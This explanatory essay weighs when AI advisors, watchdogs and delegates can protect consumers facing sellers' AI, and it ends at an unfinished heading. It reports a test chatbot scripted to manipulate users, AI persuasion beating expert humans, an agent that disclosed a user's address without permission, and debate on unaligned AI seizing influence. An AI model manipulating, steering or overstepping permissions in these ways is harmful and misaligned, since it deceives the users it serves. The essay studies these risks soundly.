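# AI advisors and delegates for people facing AI systems that out-reason them

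## Being out-modeled, and what an AI advisor or delegate is

AI advisors are AI systems that help a person deal with another party, such as a shop, an insurer or a landlord. Some only warn the person, while others recommend a reply. The most independent kind, called a delegate, negotiates and pays without asking the person at each step. The other party, called the counterpart, may be a person, a firm or the firm's own AI.

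The case for such helpers starts with firms' existing ability to predict what goods people will buy and at what price, which *Algorithmic Harm in Consumer Markets* (Bar-Gill, Sunstein and Talgam-Cohen, 2023) discusses. Such a prediction can help the buyer, for instance by pointing someone with diabetes to a suitable health product, but the seller can also use it to estimate the most that person will pay. Shoppers usually have no such forecast of the seller. They are then out-modeled, meaning that the counterpart can predict their choices much better than they can predict its choices. Being out-modeled has little to do with general intelligence, so a mattress retailer with records of a million past sales may out-model a surgeon.

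Records are one source of the advantage, and reasoning depth is another. Reasoning depth is how many steps of "what will they do, given what they expect me to do" a party can work through.

### Reasoning depth in a guessing game

Economists measure reasoning depth with a contest in which each player picks a whole number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average wins. Players who give no thought to the others pick more or less at random, so their guesses average 50. Someone who expects this picks 33. Someone who expects everyone else in a large group to pick 33 picks 22, the next step gives 15, and so on. Barak and Costa-Gomes (2025), in *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games*, count eleven steps to reach zero. Zero is the game's Nash equilibrium, which means that if everybody picks it, nobody gains by switching alone.

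The general version is called level-k reasoning. A level-0 player does not think about opponents, and a level-k player assumes the opponents are at level k−1 and plays the best reply to them. The level-k choice in the guessing game is therefore roughly 50 × (2/3)^k.

Most people stop early. *K-Level Reasoning* (2024) reports an average reasoning depth, from older experiments with this game, of 0.87 for undergraduates in a laboratory and 1.91 for readers of financial newspapers. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (Zhang and Sarkar, 2026) says that human subjects reach about four levels at most.

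Reasoning further doesn't help by itself, though. If the average guess is 29, the winning number is about 19, and a player who has reasoned all the way to zero will probably lose to someone who thought less but judged the others better. A player does best by reasoning one step further than everyone else, which requires knowing where they stop. Barak and Costa-Gomes found people misjudging this in a 2024 experiment, in which 72 students played in groups of three for a £3 prize. The students guessed 29 on average against fellow students and 23 against two language models, ChatGPT 3.5 and Claude 2, largely because more of them guessed zero against the models. Some explained that they expected the models to reason well. In fact, both models had picked 50. The students' mistake didn't hurt their chances of winning, because any guess below 50 would have beaten both models.

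Those models are long obsolete. Zhang and Sarkar tested four newer ones (Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek v4 Pro, Qwen 3.6 27B and Gemma 4 31B) in four games that they designed or altered so that the models could not recall a published answer. Correct play required one to ten steps of reasoning. When the prompt described the opponent's level, three of the models found the exact depth in 71–93% of trials, depending on the game, while Sonnet tended to fall one step short. In the other condition, the models had to infer the level from thirty of the opponent's past moves. Even with the least noisy histories, accuracy stayed above 80% in only one game, and fell to 55–66% in a second, 10–18% in a third and below 3% in the fourth.

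This second condition is closer to commerce, because a seller's system has to infer customers' reasoning levels from their past behavior. A system that can reason through ten steps therefore won't necessarily predict people well. But a large firm has far more than thirty observations, and if most customers stop after one or two steps, the seller needs only two or three.

In the level-k model, a shallower player cannot close the gap by thinking harder about a deeper one. A player at level k can model opponents only up to level k−1, and to represent a deeper opponent it would need to model someone who already models it in full. *Mitigating Deception in a Cognitive Hierarchy with Off-Policy Counterfactual Anomaly Detection* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2024) simulates the consequences in a repeated ultimatum game, where one side offers a split of some money and the other accepts or refuses,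 and a refusal leaves both with nothing. The receiver treats every offer as evidence about what sort of sender it faces. A deeper sender can work out how the receiver will update its beliefs, and so can choose offers for the beliefs they will produce. The players are software agents in a formal model, and people have resources that the model's basic receiver lacks. They can ask a friend, or sense that something is off without knowing what. The paper's proposed defense uses a mechanical version of that suspicion.

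### What prediction is worth in a bargain

Suppose an item is worth $100 to a buyer and costs the seller $60. A sale at any price in between creates a surplus of $40 (the gain from a deal compared with no deal), and the price only determines how the two sides split it. At a posted price of $80, each gains $20. Now suppose the seller can predict the buyer's reservation price, the highest price the buyer would pay, which is $100, and makes a final offer of $99. A buyer who believes the offer is final accepts, because a gain of $1 is better than nothing, and the seller gains $39. The surplus is still $40, but the seller's prediction has moved $19 of it from the buyer to the seller.

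The seller also needed the buyer to believe the offer was final and to have nowhere else to buy the item. A buyer who can get the same item elsewhere for $80 has a reservation price of $80, even if the item is worth more to them.

A seller who can predict the most each customer would pay can leave some of them with a smaller gain. Suppose an item costs the seller $60, and that half the customers would pay up to $100 and half up to $85. If the seller cannot tell them apart, an offer of $99 sells to half of them and earns $19.50 per customer on average, while an offer of $84 sells to everyone and earns $24. The seller does better to ask $84, which leaves the $100 customers with a gain of $16 each. Once the seller can tell which customers are which, it can charge the $100 customers $99, and their gain falls to $1.

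The buyer can end up with less than a $1 gain, because a reservation price reflects what the buyer believes the item is worth, and that belief may be mistaken. A buyer who thinks an item is worth $120 to them when it is worth $100 will accept a price of $119 and lose $19.

### Who proposes and who decides

An AI on the buyer's side could take part in this bargain in several ways. *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026), an experiment on bargaining with AI help, distinguishes the advisor, the coach and the delegate by who comes up with a move and who makes the final decision on it. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2026) describes a less intrusive form, the watchdog.

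| Form | Who proposes a move | Who decides | In the $100 purchase, the AI might |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watchdog | The user | The user, after any warning | warn that "final offer" may be a pressure tactic |
| Advisor | The AI | The user | recommend a counter-offer of $75 |
| Coach | The user | The user, after the AI's comments | point out that the user's draft reply reveals the $100 limit |
| Delegate | The AI | The AI | haggle and buy, on instructions the user gave beforehand |

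The watchdog and the coach both leave the first move to the user. The watchdog monitors the interaction for signs of trouble, while the coach examines what the user is about to do. Poonsiriwong and colleagues built a watchdog as a browser tool that reads a chatbot conversation turn by turn, looks for five manipulative patterns, including flattery and the pushing of particular brands, and alerts the user through an animated dog. It runs separately from the chatbot, so its warnings do not depend on the system being monitored.

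For the other forms, Zhu and colleagues point to products already on sale. An ordinary chatbot is an advisor, since it drafts something that the user may accept, edit or discard. Google's Guided Learning and OpenAI's Study Mode work as coaches, while ChatGPT Agent and Gemini's Agent Mode work as delegates. "Advisor" is also a loose term for all of these forms, and one product can change form in the middle of a task, as when a delegate stops to ask the user before it pays and so acts as an advisor for that step.

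Advisors and delegates both raise what economists call the principal-agent problem. A principal relies on an agent to act for them, but the agent has its own interests, and the principal cannot see everything the agent knows or does. An estate agent on a 2% commission earns only $200 more by holding out for another $10,000, and so has a reason to recommend the current offer. With an AI, the main concern is the interests of the company behind it. Meta plans to charge businesses a fee on purchases made through Muse, its consumer agent, according to Asianet Newsable's *Meta's Muse Hits Over 10M Users Since Launch*. If the fee were a share of the price, Meta would earn more from the $99 sale than from the $80 one, while the user, as the principal, would be $19 worse off. That would give Meta a motive for steering, which means moving a user toward a choice that serves someone else's interest,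 but it is not evidence that Meta does so. An out-modeled user would struggle to find out, because judging the advice takes the same knowledge they needed an advisor to supply.

### From comparison sites to Muse

Tools on the buyer's side are much older than language models. Kayak and Expedia gathered air fares in one place, and a service called Decide.com forecast whether the price of a product was about to change, but the customer still chose and paid. Two projects at the MIT Media Lab in 2000–2002, Impulse and MARI, went further. The shopper entered preferences about price, warranty or the seller's reputation, the system negotiated with sellers, and the shopper confirmed the deal. (Pattie Maes, who co-wrote one of the early papers on this work, is also among the authors of *AI Watchdog*.)

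These examples come from Gal and Elkin-Koren's *Algorithmic Consumers* (2017), the law article that described the next step, in which software would detect a need, pick a product, negotiate and pay, perhaps without consulting its owner. One of their illustrations is an algorithm that tracks the supply of pet food and orders more when it runs low. They complained that most legal writing on commercial algorithms dealt with the sellers' side. They expected buyers' algorithms to reduce search costs, correct for some human biases and increase buyers' bargaining power, including by grouping buyers to get better terms. They also noted that a consumer's own algorithm could use the same data from which suppliers infer the consumer's preferences.

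Muse, which Meta launched in the United States on 8 September 2026, is a version of this that anyone there can download. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026), people instruct it by message, in its app or in WhatsApp. It works on its own cloud computer, where it can open a browser, fill in forms and negotiate, and it keeps working after the user closes the app. Meta says that Muse checks with the user before it sends an email or makes a purchase, and that a second agent, the Sentinel, must approve anything Muse sends to the internet. On that description, Muse is a delegate for the work leading up to a purchase and an advisor on the purchase itself. The basic version is free, and subscriptions for heavier use cost $20 and $100 a month, according to Khaleej Times' *Meta launches AI agent 'Muse' that can access other apps* (2026).

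People took up Muse quickly. In October, Mark Zuckerberg told analysts that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts and that about 25% of them used Muse on any given day, according to KSAT's *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates* (2026). These are Meta's own figures, and they imply about 2.5 million daily users. The analytics firm Sensor Tower estimated 10.9 million downloads, according to The Daily Upside's *Meta's Muse Is Everywhere and Nowhere in Latest Earnings Result*, which roughly fits Meta's account figure, although not everyone who downloads Muse sets up an account. Zuckerberg also said that people use Muse for shopping more than for anything else. Some companies restrict Muse's access over security concerns, according to Global News' *Meta's AI strategy focused on Muse growth as legal challenges dent earnings* (2026).

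It is much harder to say whether users end up better off. In its launch post, Meta promises better results with less effort, such as "selling a car for more", but gives no measurements. The available evidence is anecdotal. Bob Lindsey, a retired technology worker in Houston, described his experience to NPR for NEPM's *AI agents can save you money*, broadcast in December 2026. He had given Muse access to his inbox, which meant giving up some privacy, and asked it to clear out old emails. Muse found a receipt for a pair of dress shirts at about $70 and a later advertisement from the same store with the same shirts on sale, and suggested that he ask for a price match. The store refused. Muse then drafted a request for a one-time courtesy exception, Lindsey sent it, and the store refunded him $54.11. He also had Muse telephone to cancel one subscription and negotiate a lower price for another,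 which he says saves him about $500 a year. Another user told NPR that his agent had given his home address to a buyer on Facebook Marketplace without permission.

The refund, the best documented of these savings, came from advice. Lindsey wrote to the store himself both times, and Muse acted as a delegate only in the phone calls. Nothing in the story suggests that the store had out-modeled him. He had missed a sale, and Muse connected two emails that he would never have thought to compare. That is a different problem from facing a seller that has predicted his limit and holds at $99.

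## When an advisor can close the gap and when it cannot

A buyer who ends up paying $99 may have been at a disadvantage in several ways at once. The seller may know more than the buyer (information) or reason further from what they both know (computation). It may be able to negotiate for longer (patience) or be good at persuading the buyer (susceptibility to persuasion). The buyer may also have nowhere else to go (lack of alternatives). An advisor can do a lot about some of these five disadvantages but very little about others.

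### Information and computation

Missing information is often the easiest gap to close. An advisor can look up what other shops charge, or notice that the price has dropped since the purchase, as Muse did with Lindsey's shirts. It can't see the seller's private records or erase what the seller has already learned about the user, although a coach can stop the user from giving away more.

Sometimes an advisor can work out part of what the seller is hiding. *LLM Agents for Bargaining with Utility-based Feedback* (Oh, Aghazada and colleagues, 2025) introduces BargainArena, a set of simulated sales in which one language model plays the buyer and another plays the seller. The buyer doesn't know what the item cost the seller. In one version, the buyer received scores for its plans as feedback, which encouraged it to keep an explicit guess at that cost. One buyer raised its guess from $300 to $350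 after the seller came down by only $50, which the buyer took as a sign of firmness. A seller that conceded slowly on purpose would also have pushed the guess up. The feedback improved the scores of all five buyer models, but the main evaluation used the same scoring method as the feedback, which favors buyers that received it.

Knowing the seller's cost helps only if it changes what the buyer can do. In the $100 purchase, a buyer who learns that the item cost the seller $60 knows that the seller gives up $39 if the buyer leaves, which is a good reason to doubt that the "final" offer is final. If the offer really is final, knowing the cost doesn't help the buyer.

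Some computational problems also have an answer that the counterpart cannot change. A phone contract costs the same over two years, including fees, however clever the phone company's AI is, so an advisor only has to be good at reading contracts and adding up. Calling a bluff is harder because whether to refuse a "final" offer depends on what the seller expects the buyer to do. It then matters how deeply the advisor reasons compared with the seller's system. The advisor also needs to know how deeply that system reasons, and the models in Zhang and Sarkar's experiments often failed to infer this from past moves.

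### Patience

Unlike people, AI systems do not get tired of negotiating. *Artificial Influence* (2023) lists this as one reason an AI might out-persuade a dedicated human, since it can keep a conversation going for as long as the other person will stay. *Personality Engineering with AI Agents* (Vaccaro and Curhan, 2026) argues that an AI negotiator can also stay friendly when the other side is hostile, and can start its next negotiation unaffected by the last. Neither work tests whether a tireless AI protects a tired person.

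If tiredness is the problem, a delegate should help more than an advisor, because someone with an advisor still has to read each offer and decide. When Muse phoned to cancel Lindsey's subscription, he didn't have to make the call himself.

How long someone can hold out in bargaining also depends on what they lose by waiting. A tenant who has to move out on Friday can't wait until Monday for a lower rent, even with a delegate that never tires. The delegate could only have helped by starting the search earlier.

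Staying calm may also protect people less than it seems to. Vaccaro and Curhan cite an experiment by Sinaceur and Tiedens in which negotiators who showed anger won concessions, but only from counterparts with poor alternatives to a deal. If those counterparts conceded because they needed the deal, a calm delegate in their place would have had the same reason to concede.

### Susceptibility to persuasion

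*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compares how far AI systems and skilled human persuaders can move people's opinions. Across four experiments, 6,923 people had 18,978 text conversations. In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with one of ten British policy positions from 0 to 100, talked with a persuader for a median of 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. The researchers did not tell them whether the persuader was human or AI. A control group talked with an AI about a non-political topic.

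The AI beat every group of human persuaders, even though the best persuaders in most groups won prizes of up to £1,000. The 56 debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. They chose the topics themselves and did about eight hours of paid research.

| Human persuaders | Their effect on opinions, compared with the control group | How much further the AI moved opinions |
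|---|---|---|
| Randomly recruited online workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |

In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with the control group, canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years increased the average donation by about 7 pence, and the AI increased it by about 21 pence.

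The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. Debaters wrote 54 words per message on average and took about 95 seconds, while the AI wrote 294 words in under a second. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) also points to factual richness as the main factor in persuasion in earlier experiments. It describes the evidence on tailoring messages to the individual as conflicting, since one team found a significant benefit and another found only a small one. An AI can apparently be very persuasive without knowing much about the person, so an advisor would not remove the problem by keeping the user's data private.

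An advisor could reduce the volume by condensing long messages or delaying them for a minute, but the experiment suggests that this would help only in part. The AI restricted to shorter, slower messages still moved opinions by roughly 10 points, compared with about 14 for the unrestricted one. The experiment also changed length and speed together, so it is unclear which mattered. An AI that writes short messages may also choose its points better than an advisor that cuts down long ones.

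Fact-checking looks more useful, because a watchdog that flagged false claims would tell users something that participants mostly failed to notice. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no relation to whether participants thought their partner had lied (a correlation of 0.05), and false claims persuaded about as well as true ones. The watchdog would not catch a seller who tells only the truth but leaves out unfavorable facts. For that, the user needs an advisor that supplies the missing facts. The participants had no advisor, so all of these remedies are untested.

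Some evidence supports the advice to sleep on it. When Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. But they did not measure it after a day or a week, and someone who signs a contract during the conversation is still bound by it after the effect fades.

Training in advance had no clear effect. In two four-hour sessions, 43 of the debaters used a tool that let them practice against the AI and see what it would have said at any point in their earlier conversations. Their average effect rose by 1.0 point, which the researchers could not distinguish from no change. These people were learning to persuade, and learning to resist persuasion may be easier, but the result is a reason not to expect a few hours of practice to make someone a match for an AI.

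An AI on the user's side can be swayed too. In BargainArena, sellers opened at either $520 or $550 for a camera. The three buyers, all Gemini 1.0 or 1.5 models, paid between $5 and $15 more on average after the higher opening price. These models are old, and newer ones may resist this better. A person who appoints a delegate to avoid being influenced should still find out whether the delegate can be influenced.

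### Lack of alternatives

An advisor that finds another shop selling the item for $80 saves the buyer from paying $99. This may be the most valuable thing an advisor can do for a buyer who didn't know about the other shop. If there is no other shop, the advisor can't find a better price, but it can still tell the buyer to do without the item, which is good advice when the item isn't worth $99. Gal and Elkin-Koren's idea of grouping buyers goes further, because a seller has much more to lose when a thousand customers refuse together.

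BargainArena gives some indication of how AI buyers fare against a single seller. Each buyer's score has three parts:

score = 1.01 × (reservation price − price paid) / (reservation price − seller's cost) + 0.88 × (opening price − price paid) / (opening price − seller's cost) + 1.10 × match

The first part is the share of the surplus that the buyer keeps. The second is how far the buyer brought the opening price down toward the seller's cost. The match is a score of up to 1 for how closely the item bought resembles the one the buyer wanted. The weights come from the choices of 20 people who compared pairs of negotiations.

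Oh and colleagues write that monopoly led to poorer outcomes for buyers across all models. With several products on offer, the scores of all five models did fall, by 0.13 on average. With a single product, four of the five did worse. The exception was GPT-4o-mini, whose score barely changed (from 1.228 to 1.230) while its share of completed deals rose from 74.4% to 79.6%. The average fall was 0.10. If the seller in the $100 purchase opened at $120, that fall would correspond to paying about $2.50 more, assuming price alone accounted for it.

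That is much less than a seller with no competitors could take in theory. The researchers created the "monopoly" by describing it in the models' instructions, and the sellers may not have fully exploited it. The models, from the GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 families, are also out of date. The arithmetic of the final offer is a stronger reason to expect little from an advisor here, because it stays the same however good the buyer's AI becomes.

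### Copying the stronger side's strategy

A user whose advisor is as capable as the counterpart's AI might be able to close the gap by doing whatever the counterpart does. Paul Christiano's *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019) examines this idea on a much larger scale, in competition between humanity and an unaligned AI, one that pursues goals of its own.

Suppose people control 99% of the world's resources and an unaligned AI controls 1%. People could divide into 99 groups with 1% each. If every group has an aligned AI as able as the unaligned one, every group can follow the same strategy as the unaligned AI. All hundred parties are then in the same position, so each can expect 1% of the influence over the future, and people together can expect 99%. They might do even better by cooperating against the unaligned AI.

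The argument depends on the strategy-stealing assumption, which is that for any strategy open to the unaligned AI, a similarly sized group of people has an analogous strategy that wins them about as much "flexible influence". Flexible influence is influence, such as money, that is useful for many different goals. The name of the assumption comes from a proof about games like tic-tac-toe, where an extra move never hurts. If the second player had a winning strategy, the first player could make any opening move and then use that strategy. Both players would then win, which is impossible, so the second player cannot have a winning strategy.

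Christiano discusses several ways the assumption could fail. The most basic is that people may not have an aligned AI as capable as the rival's, so the rival can think in ways they can't copy. People may also care less about the distant future than the unaligned AI does, and so devote less of their resources to influencing it. Christiano expected this to give the AI a one-time advantage but not to change the competition after that. In the comments under his post, he added that people might hand their resources to an unaligned AI because it seems like a good idea at the time. A shopper who trusts an advisor that secretly works for the store makes the same mistake on a small scale.

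Wei Dai was the most persistent critic in those comments. He thought that even a one-time advantage could deprive people of much of what the future might hold. He mainly objected that people cannot copy a strategy they are unable to understand. If the aligned AI defers to its user's judgment, it will leave the user's mistakes in place for a rival to exploit, but if it overrides that judgment, it is unclear whether the user is still in control.

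Christiano answered that the user would ask for something closer to "make me money, and then make sure that I remain in control" than to a narrow instruction such as to start a car company. Dai replied that Christiano seemed to be using narrow wishes to argue that the AI is safe and broad ones to argue that it can compete. Christiano said that the narrow versions were only steps in training. People would deploy an AI that had learned from an even smarter one, and "control" would mean what the user would count as control after proper reflection. Dai and another commenter, riceissa, still found this confusing, partly because people often change their minds on reflection, so an AI that served the reflective user could leave the present one unhappy.

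A similar dispute arises in ordinary purchases. If the user must understand a recommendation before accepting it, the advisor can't recommend anything too subtle for the user to follow. A delegate told to get the best price has more freedom, but the user may not be able to tell whether it used that freedom well.

The assumption also requires two sides of similar size with similar options, and a shopper has neither the size nor the options of a store. Even if both used the same AI, the store would still have far more data and would still set the price.

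### Whether a weaker advisor can help

A weaker advisor might still be useful if checking a move is easier than devising one. It takes some skill to write a loan contract that hides a penalty for early repayment in clause 31, but only careful reading to find it. Other traps, including many in chess, are harder to check because the harm appears only several steps later.

Zane's *Deception Chess* (2023), posted on the forum LessWrong, reports a small test of whether a person can check advice from better players. In the two games Zane organized, a weak player faced a chess program with advice from three stronger human players, two of whom were secretly trying to make him lose. Zane meant the set-up to resemble a person taking advice from AI systems that may be hostile.

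In the first, a player named Alex beat the program Komodo 12. Zane roughly estimated Alex's rating at 800–900, the program's at 1200–1300 and the advisors' at up to 1500–1600. Alex focused on judging the suggested moves and did not try to test the advisors. He said they often suggested moves he recognized as good but would not have thought of, and that judging moves was much easier than finding them. He was worse at judging people, and at the end he thought there was a 70% chance that the wrong advisor was the honest one.

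Alex was also lucky. The liar he trusted had planned to give good advice first and betray him later, but the program collapsed before he got the chance. At one point this liar invented a danger to Alex's queen to steer him away from the move the liar thought was best. The danger turned out to be real, so the lie saved Alex from a serious mistake. Suspicion also hurt Alex late in the game, when he turned down a sound suggestion from the honest advisor because it looked like a trap.

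The player lost the second game. He was new to chess, and his advisors were rated about 1900 on Chess.com, well above the program's official 1400. With time running out, he followed a liar's suggestion to capture a rook, although the honest advisor insisted that it was a terrible blunder. The program took his queen on the next move. The honest advisor had found it hard to explain anything more than a move or two ahead to a player who was still confused by the notation.

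Two games can't establish much, and the deliberate lying makes them a harder case than ordinary advice. They suggest that checking advice takes some skill and time, and that a complete beginner may have neither. The advisors were also stronger than the program, so the games don't show whether an advisor weaker than the counterpart would help.

A study of the board game Diplomacy comes closer. Seven players compete for territory, negotiate in private and then reveal their moves at the same time, so they have to predict and persuade one another. *Personalized Help for Optimizing Low-Skilled Users' Strategy* (Gu, Wongkamjan and colleagues, 2024) adapts Cicero, a Diplomacy-playing AI from 2022, to advise players. The researchers ran twelve games with 41 players, some experienced and some new to the game. On each turn, they randomly gave each player suggested moves, suggested messages, both or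 neither.

Players gained the most territory on turns with both move and message advice. Move advice alone also helped slightly, while turns with message advice alone or no advice went slightly worse. The effects per turn were small, but with both kinds of advice, beginners performed at about the level of experienced players. Beginners accepted only 32.6% of the suggested moves and 6.3% of the suggested messages, while experienced players accepted 6.4% and 3.4%. Gu and colleagues conclude that reading advice can help even someone who doesn't follow it.

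Cicero also played in these twelve games against the people it was advising, so they faced an AI as strong as their advisor. Cicero won eight. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024) describes an earlier series in the same format without advice, in which Cicero won 20 of 24 games. The drop from 83% to 67% might be due to the advice, but with so few games it could easily be chance, and the number of human players also differed. Cicero is an old system built for one game, but it is probably also true of other systems that an advisor can help people without making them equal to the AI they face.

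None of these experiments pitted advised people against an AI stronger than their advisor. In the Diplomacy games the two were equal, and in Deception Chess the counterpart was weaker. The coached debaters competed with a stronger AI, but they were coached beforehand and talked to members of the public, not to the AI. We can therefore only reason about whether a weaker advisor helps against a stronger counterpart. The argument that it does is good for anything the advisor can look up, add up or read carefully, because the right answer does not depend on how clever the other side is, but it is weak for bluffing and long-range planning.

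### Deciding whether an advisor is worth having

The following questions apply this to a particular purchase or dispute.

1. Does the user have an alternative, or could an advisor find one? If so, the search may be worth more than any advice about what to say. If not, the main use of an advisor is to judge whether the deal is better than nothing.
2. Could someone look up or calculate what the user is missing? Even a modest advisor can compare prices and find fees. No advisor can look into the seller's private records.
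3. Is the user tired, or up against a deadline? A delegate can take over a tiring negotiation. A deadline calls for an earlier start.
4. Will the other side try to persuade the user at length? The advisor can then check the claims and say what the other side has left out. If waiting costs nothing, the user should also put off the decision.
5. Could the user recognize good advice after hearing the reasons for it? Alex could, and the beginner in the second chess game could not. A user who can't is relying entirely on the advisor's competence and loyalty.
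6. Does success depend on guessing what the counterpart will do next? Against a stronger AI, a weaker advisor may do more good by steering clear of the guessing, for instance by finding a seller with fixed prices.
7. Can the user undo a mistake? Returning a pair of shirts is easy, but withdrawing from a signed lease usually isn't, so the lease deserves a second opinion from someone other than the advisor.
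8. Is the likely gain larger than the cost in money, time and privacy? One month of Muse's cheaper subscription costs $20, which is more than the $19 at stake between the $80 and $99 prices.

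## Choosing between warnings, advice and delegation

A user who wants AI help has to decide how much to leave to it. Researchers have tested warnings, advice, coaching and delegation on people. Economists have also calculated how much someone loses by taking a biased expert's advice, and compared that with letting the expert decide.

### Warnings during a conversation

Poonsiriwong and colleagues tested their watchdog on 150 people in the United States. Each participant planned a week in Paris with a chatbot and then used it to research a work presentation about social media. The researchers had instructed the chatbot, which ran on GPT-4o, to manipulate the user at fixed points, in 10 of its 28 replies. It flattered the user, favored one brand, claimed to have human memories, slipped in topics the user hadn't asked about, or gave harmful advice, which could be as mild as encouraging someone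 to overeat on vacation. After each of these replies, the user made a choice. In one case, the chatbot praised the more expensive of two real hotels, which also had the lower Google rating.

Thirty people took part in each of five conditions.

| Condition | Choices that followed the chatbot's steering | Manipulative replies that users flagged |
|---|---|---|
| No watchdog | 71.7% | 3.7% |
| Briefing on the five patterns beforehand | 60.0% | 10.0% |
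| Briefing, plus writing an example of manipulation | 59.3% | 10.7% |
| Immediate warnings that the user could dismiss | 53.7% | 4.3% |
| Immediate warnings that required a written reply | 63.0% | 0.7% |

Only the dismissable warnings had a statistically significant effect on choices. With these warnings, 13% of people chose the worse hotel, compared with 50% without a watchdog. The researchers had predicted that requiring a reply would work best, because it would make people stop and think. They suggest that replying may instead have used up attention people needed to judge the chatbot's message, but they did not measure attention. The difference between the two kinds of warning could also be due to chance.

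The warnings changed people's choices but did not make them better at pointing out manipulation. Participants could click a flag beside any message that seemed manipulative, and 80% of them never flagged a manipulative one. People who received the dismissable warnings flagged hardly more than people with no watchdog, and did not report noticing more manipulation afterwards. Some may have seen no point in flagging a message the watchdog had just warned them about. But users flagged the chatbot's claims to human experience more often than any other pattern, and still followed 73% of the suggestions that came with them. A watchdog that only teaches people to recognize manipulation may therefore not protect them.

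In the successful condition, the watchdog gave about 13 warnings per person, and about four of those were false alarms about replies that the researchers had not scripted to be manipulative. The warnings may have worked partly by making people suspicious of the chatbot in general. The compliance figures cover only the manipulative replies, so they do not show whether warned users also turned down good suggestions. If so, the 18-point improvement overstates the benefit.

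The researchers also counted 54 unanswered choices out of 1,500 as resistance, too few to explain the result unless nearly all of them fell in one condition. A more serious limit is that nobody paid for a hotel or had to stay in it, so participants had little reason to check what the chatbot told them. The chatbot also kept to its schedule whatever the watchdog did, whereas a seller's AI could change its approach.

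Even with the best warnings, people followed the chatbot's steering more than half the time. Warnings can make someone hesitate to book a hotel, but they don't help them find a better one.

### Advice, coaching and delegation in a trading game

Zhu and colleagues compared the more active forms of help in a three-player trading game. Each player starts with ten chips in each of four colors. A green chip is worth 50 cents to everyone, but players have their own private values for the other colors, so they can gain by swapping chips they value little for chips they value more. On each turn, one player proposes a trade, such as 7 red chips for 3 green ones, and the other two privately accept or decline. If both accept, one of them gets the trade at random. The game ends after nine turns.

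The 243 participants played three games each, with an advisor available in one, a coach in another and a delegate in the third. All three assistants ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash. On any turn, players could ignore the AI and play by themselves. If they used the delegate, they could read its reasons for each move but couldn't stop it from moving. Each player received $10 and a bonus that depended on their gains and averaged $4.50.

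The researchers measured each group's surplus as a percentage of the most its three players could have gained together. Groups without AI had reached 53.7% in an earlier experiment with the same game.

| Form available | Group surplus compared with no AI | p-value | p-value after correction | Players who would choose it again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advisor | +0.6 points | 0.89 | 1.00 | 44% |
| Coach | +2.6 points | 0.51 | 1.00 | 15% |
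| Delegate | +8.4 points | 0.033 | 0.10 | 19% |

The remaining 21% of players wanted no AI. Players who preferred the advisor often said it helped them while leaving them in control. Those who wanted no AI also cited control, or said they did not trust the AI.

Players therefore preferred the advisor, while groups seemed to do best with the delegate. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to what they call a human filter. A delegate's proposals reached the other players unaltered, but players with an advisor or coach could ignore or change the AI's suggestions. In the advisor games, accepted trades that began with the AI's help produced an average joint gain of 3.20, compared with 2.68 for trades players came up with alone. But players asked the advisor for help with only 55% of their proposals. When they did, they altered 29% of its recommendations before sending them, and made the trade smaller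 more often than larger. Coached players changed only about 30% of their draft proposals, and when deciding on someone else's offer, they stuck to their first answer 96% of the time.

### How strong the case for delegation is

The delegate result is weaker than the paper's summary suggests. Its p-value of 0.033 means that if delegates made no difference, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about 3% of the time. But the researchers compared three forms of help with the no-AI groups, which made it more likely that at least one comparison would show a large gap by chance. After they corrected for this, the p-value rose to 0.10, above the usual cutoff of 0.05. The estimated gain for an individual player had a p-value above 0.05 even before correction.

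The no-AI groups are also a problem because they came from an earlier study, which had the same rules and pay but used different people at a different time. Comparing the advisor games with the delegate games avoids this problem, since the same people played both. In an additional analysis that accounted for how often players used the AI, the advisor and delegate games did not differ significantly (p = 0.28).

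The size of the gain is also puzzling. When AIs played all three positions in simulations, they reached 59.5% of the possible surplus. Groups with access to the delegate reached about 62%, although players used it for only about half of their proposals. People and AI may complement each other in this game. Chance, or some difference between the two sets of participants, may also have inflated the estimate.

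The human filter explains little of the gap between advisor games and delegate games. Players completed about as many AI-assisted trades in both, and these trades were about equally good:

| | Advisor games | Delegate games |
|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted trades | 158, with an average joint gain of 3.20 | 160, with an average joint gain of 3.29 |
| Trades that players proposed by themselves | 157, with an average joint gain of 2.68 | 186, with an average joint gain of 3.11 |

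Nearly 90% of the difference in total gains comes from the trades in the second row, where there was no AI recommendation to dilute. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the delegate's good offers led the other players to bargain better too. But the advisor games had just as many good AI-assisted trades and no such improvement. The researchers acknowledge that skilled bargainers may instead have chosen to play for themselves when the only alternative was to hand over the whole move. In the delegate games, players who never used the delegate for a proposal did gain slightly more than those who used it (21.8% versus 20.1% of the possible group surplus).

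The timing of the game put advice at a disadvantage. Players had 60 seconds for each proposal, and the AI took about 11 of them to respond. With an advisor or coach, the player then had to read the response and decide what to do in the time left, while the delegate made the move itself. A tenant with a week to consider a lease might make much better use of advice.

For someone who is out-modeled, though, the main limitation is that players faced people with access to the same help, not a stronger AI. The game also rewards finding trades that benefit both sides, whereas the buyer in the $100 purchase wants to keep as much as possible of a $40 surplus. A delegate that is good at finding such trades may still be bad at refusing $99. Finally, the researchers hid who was using AI, and people may make worse offers to a party they know is an AI.

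The experiment shows that many people want to keep control and do not use good advice, but it is weak evidence that they would earn more by delegating.

### What a biased advisor costs

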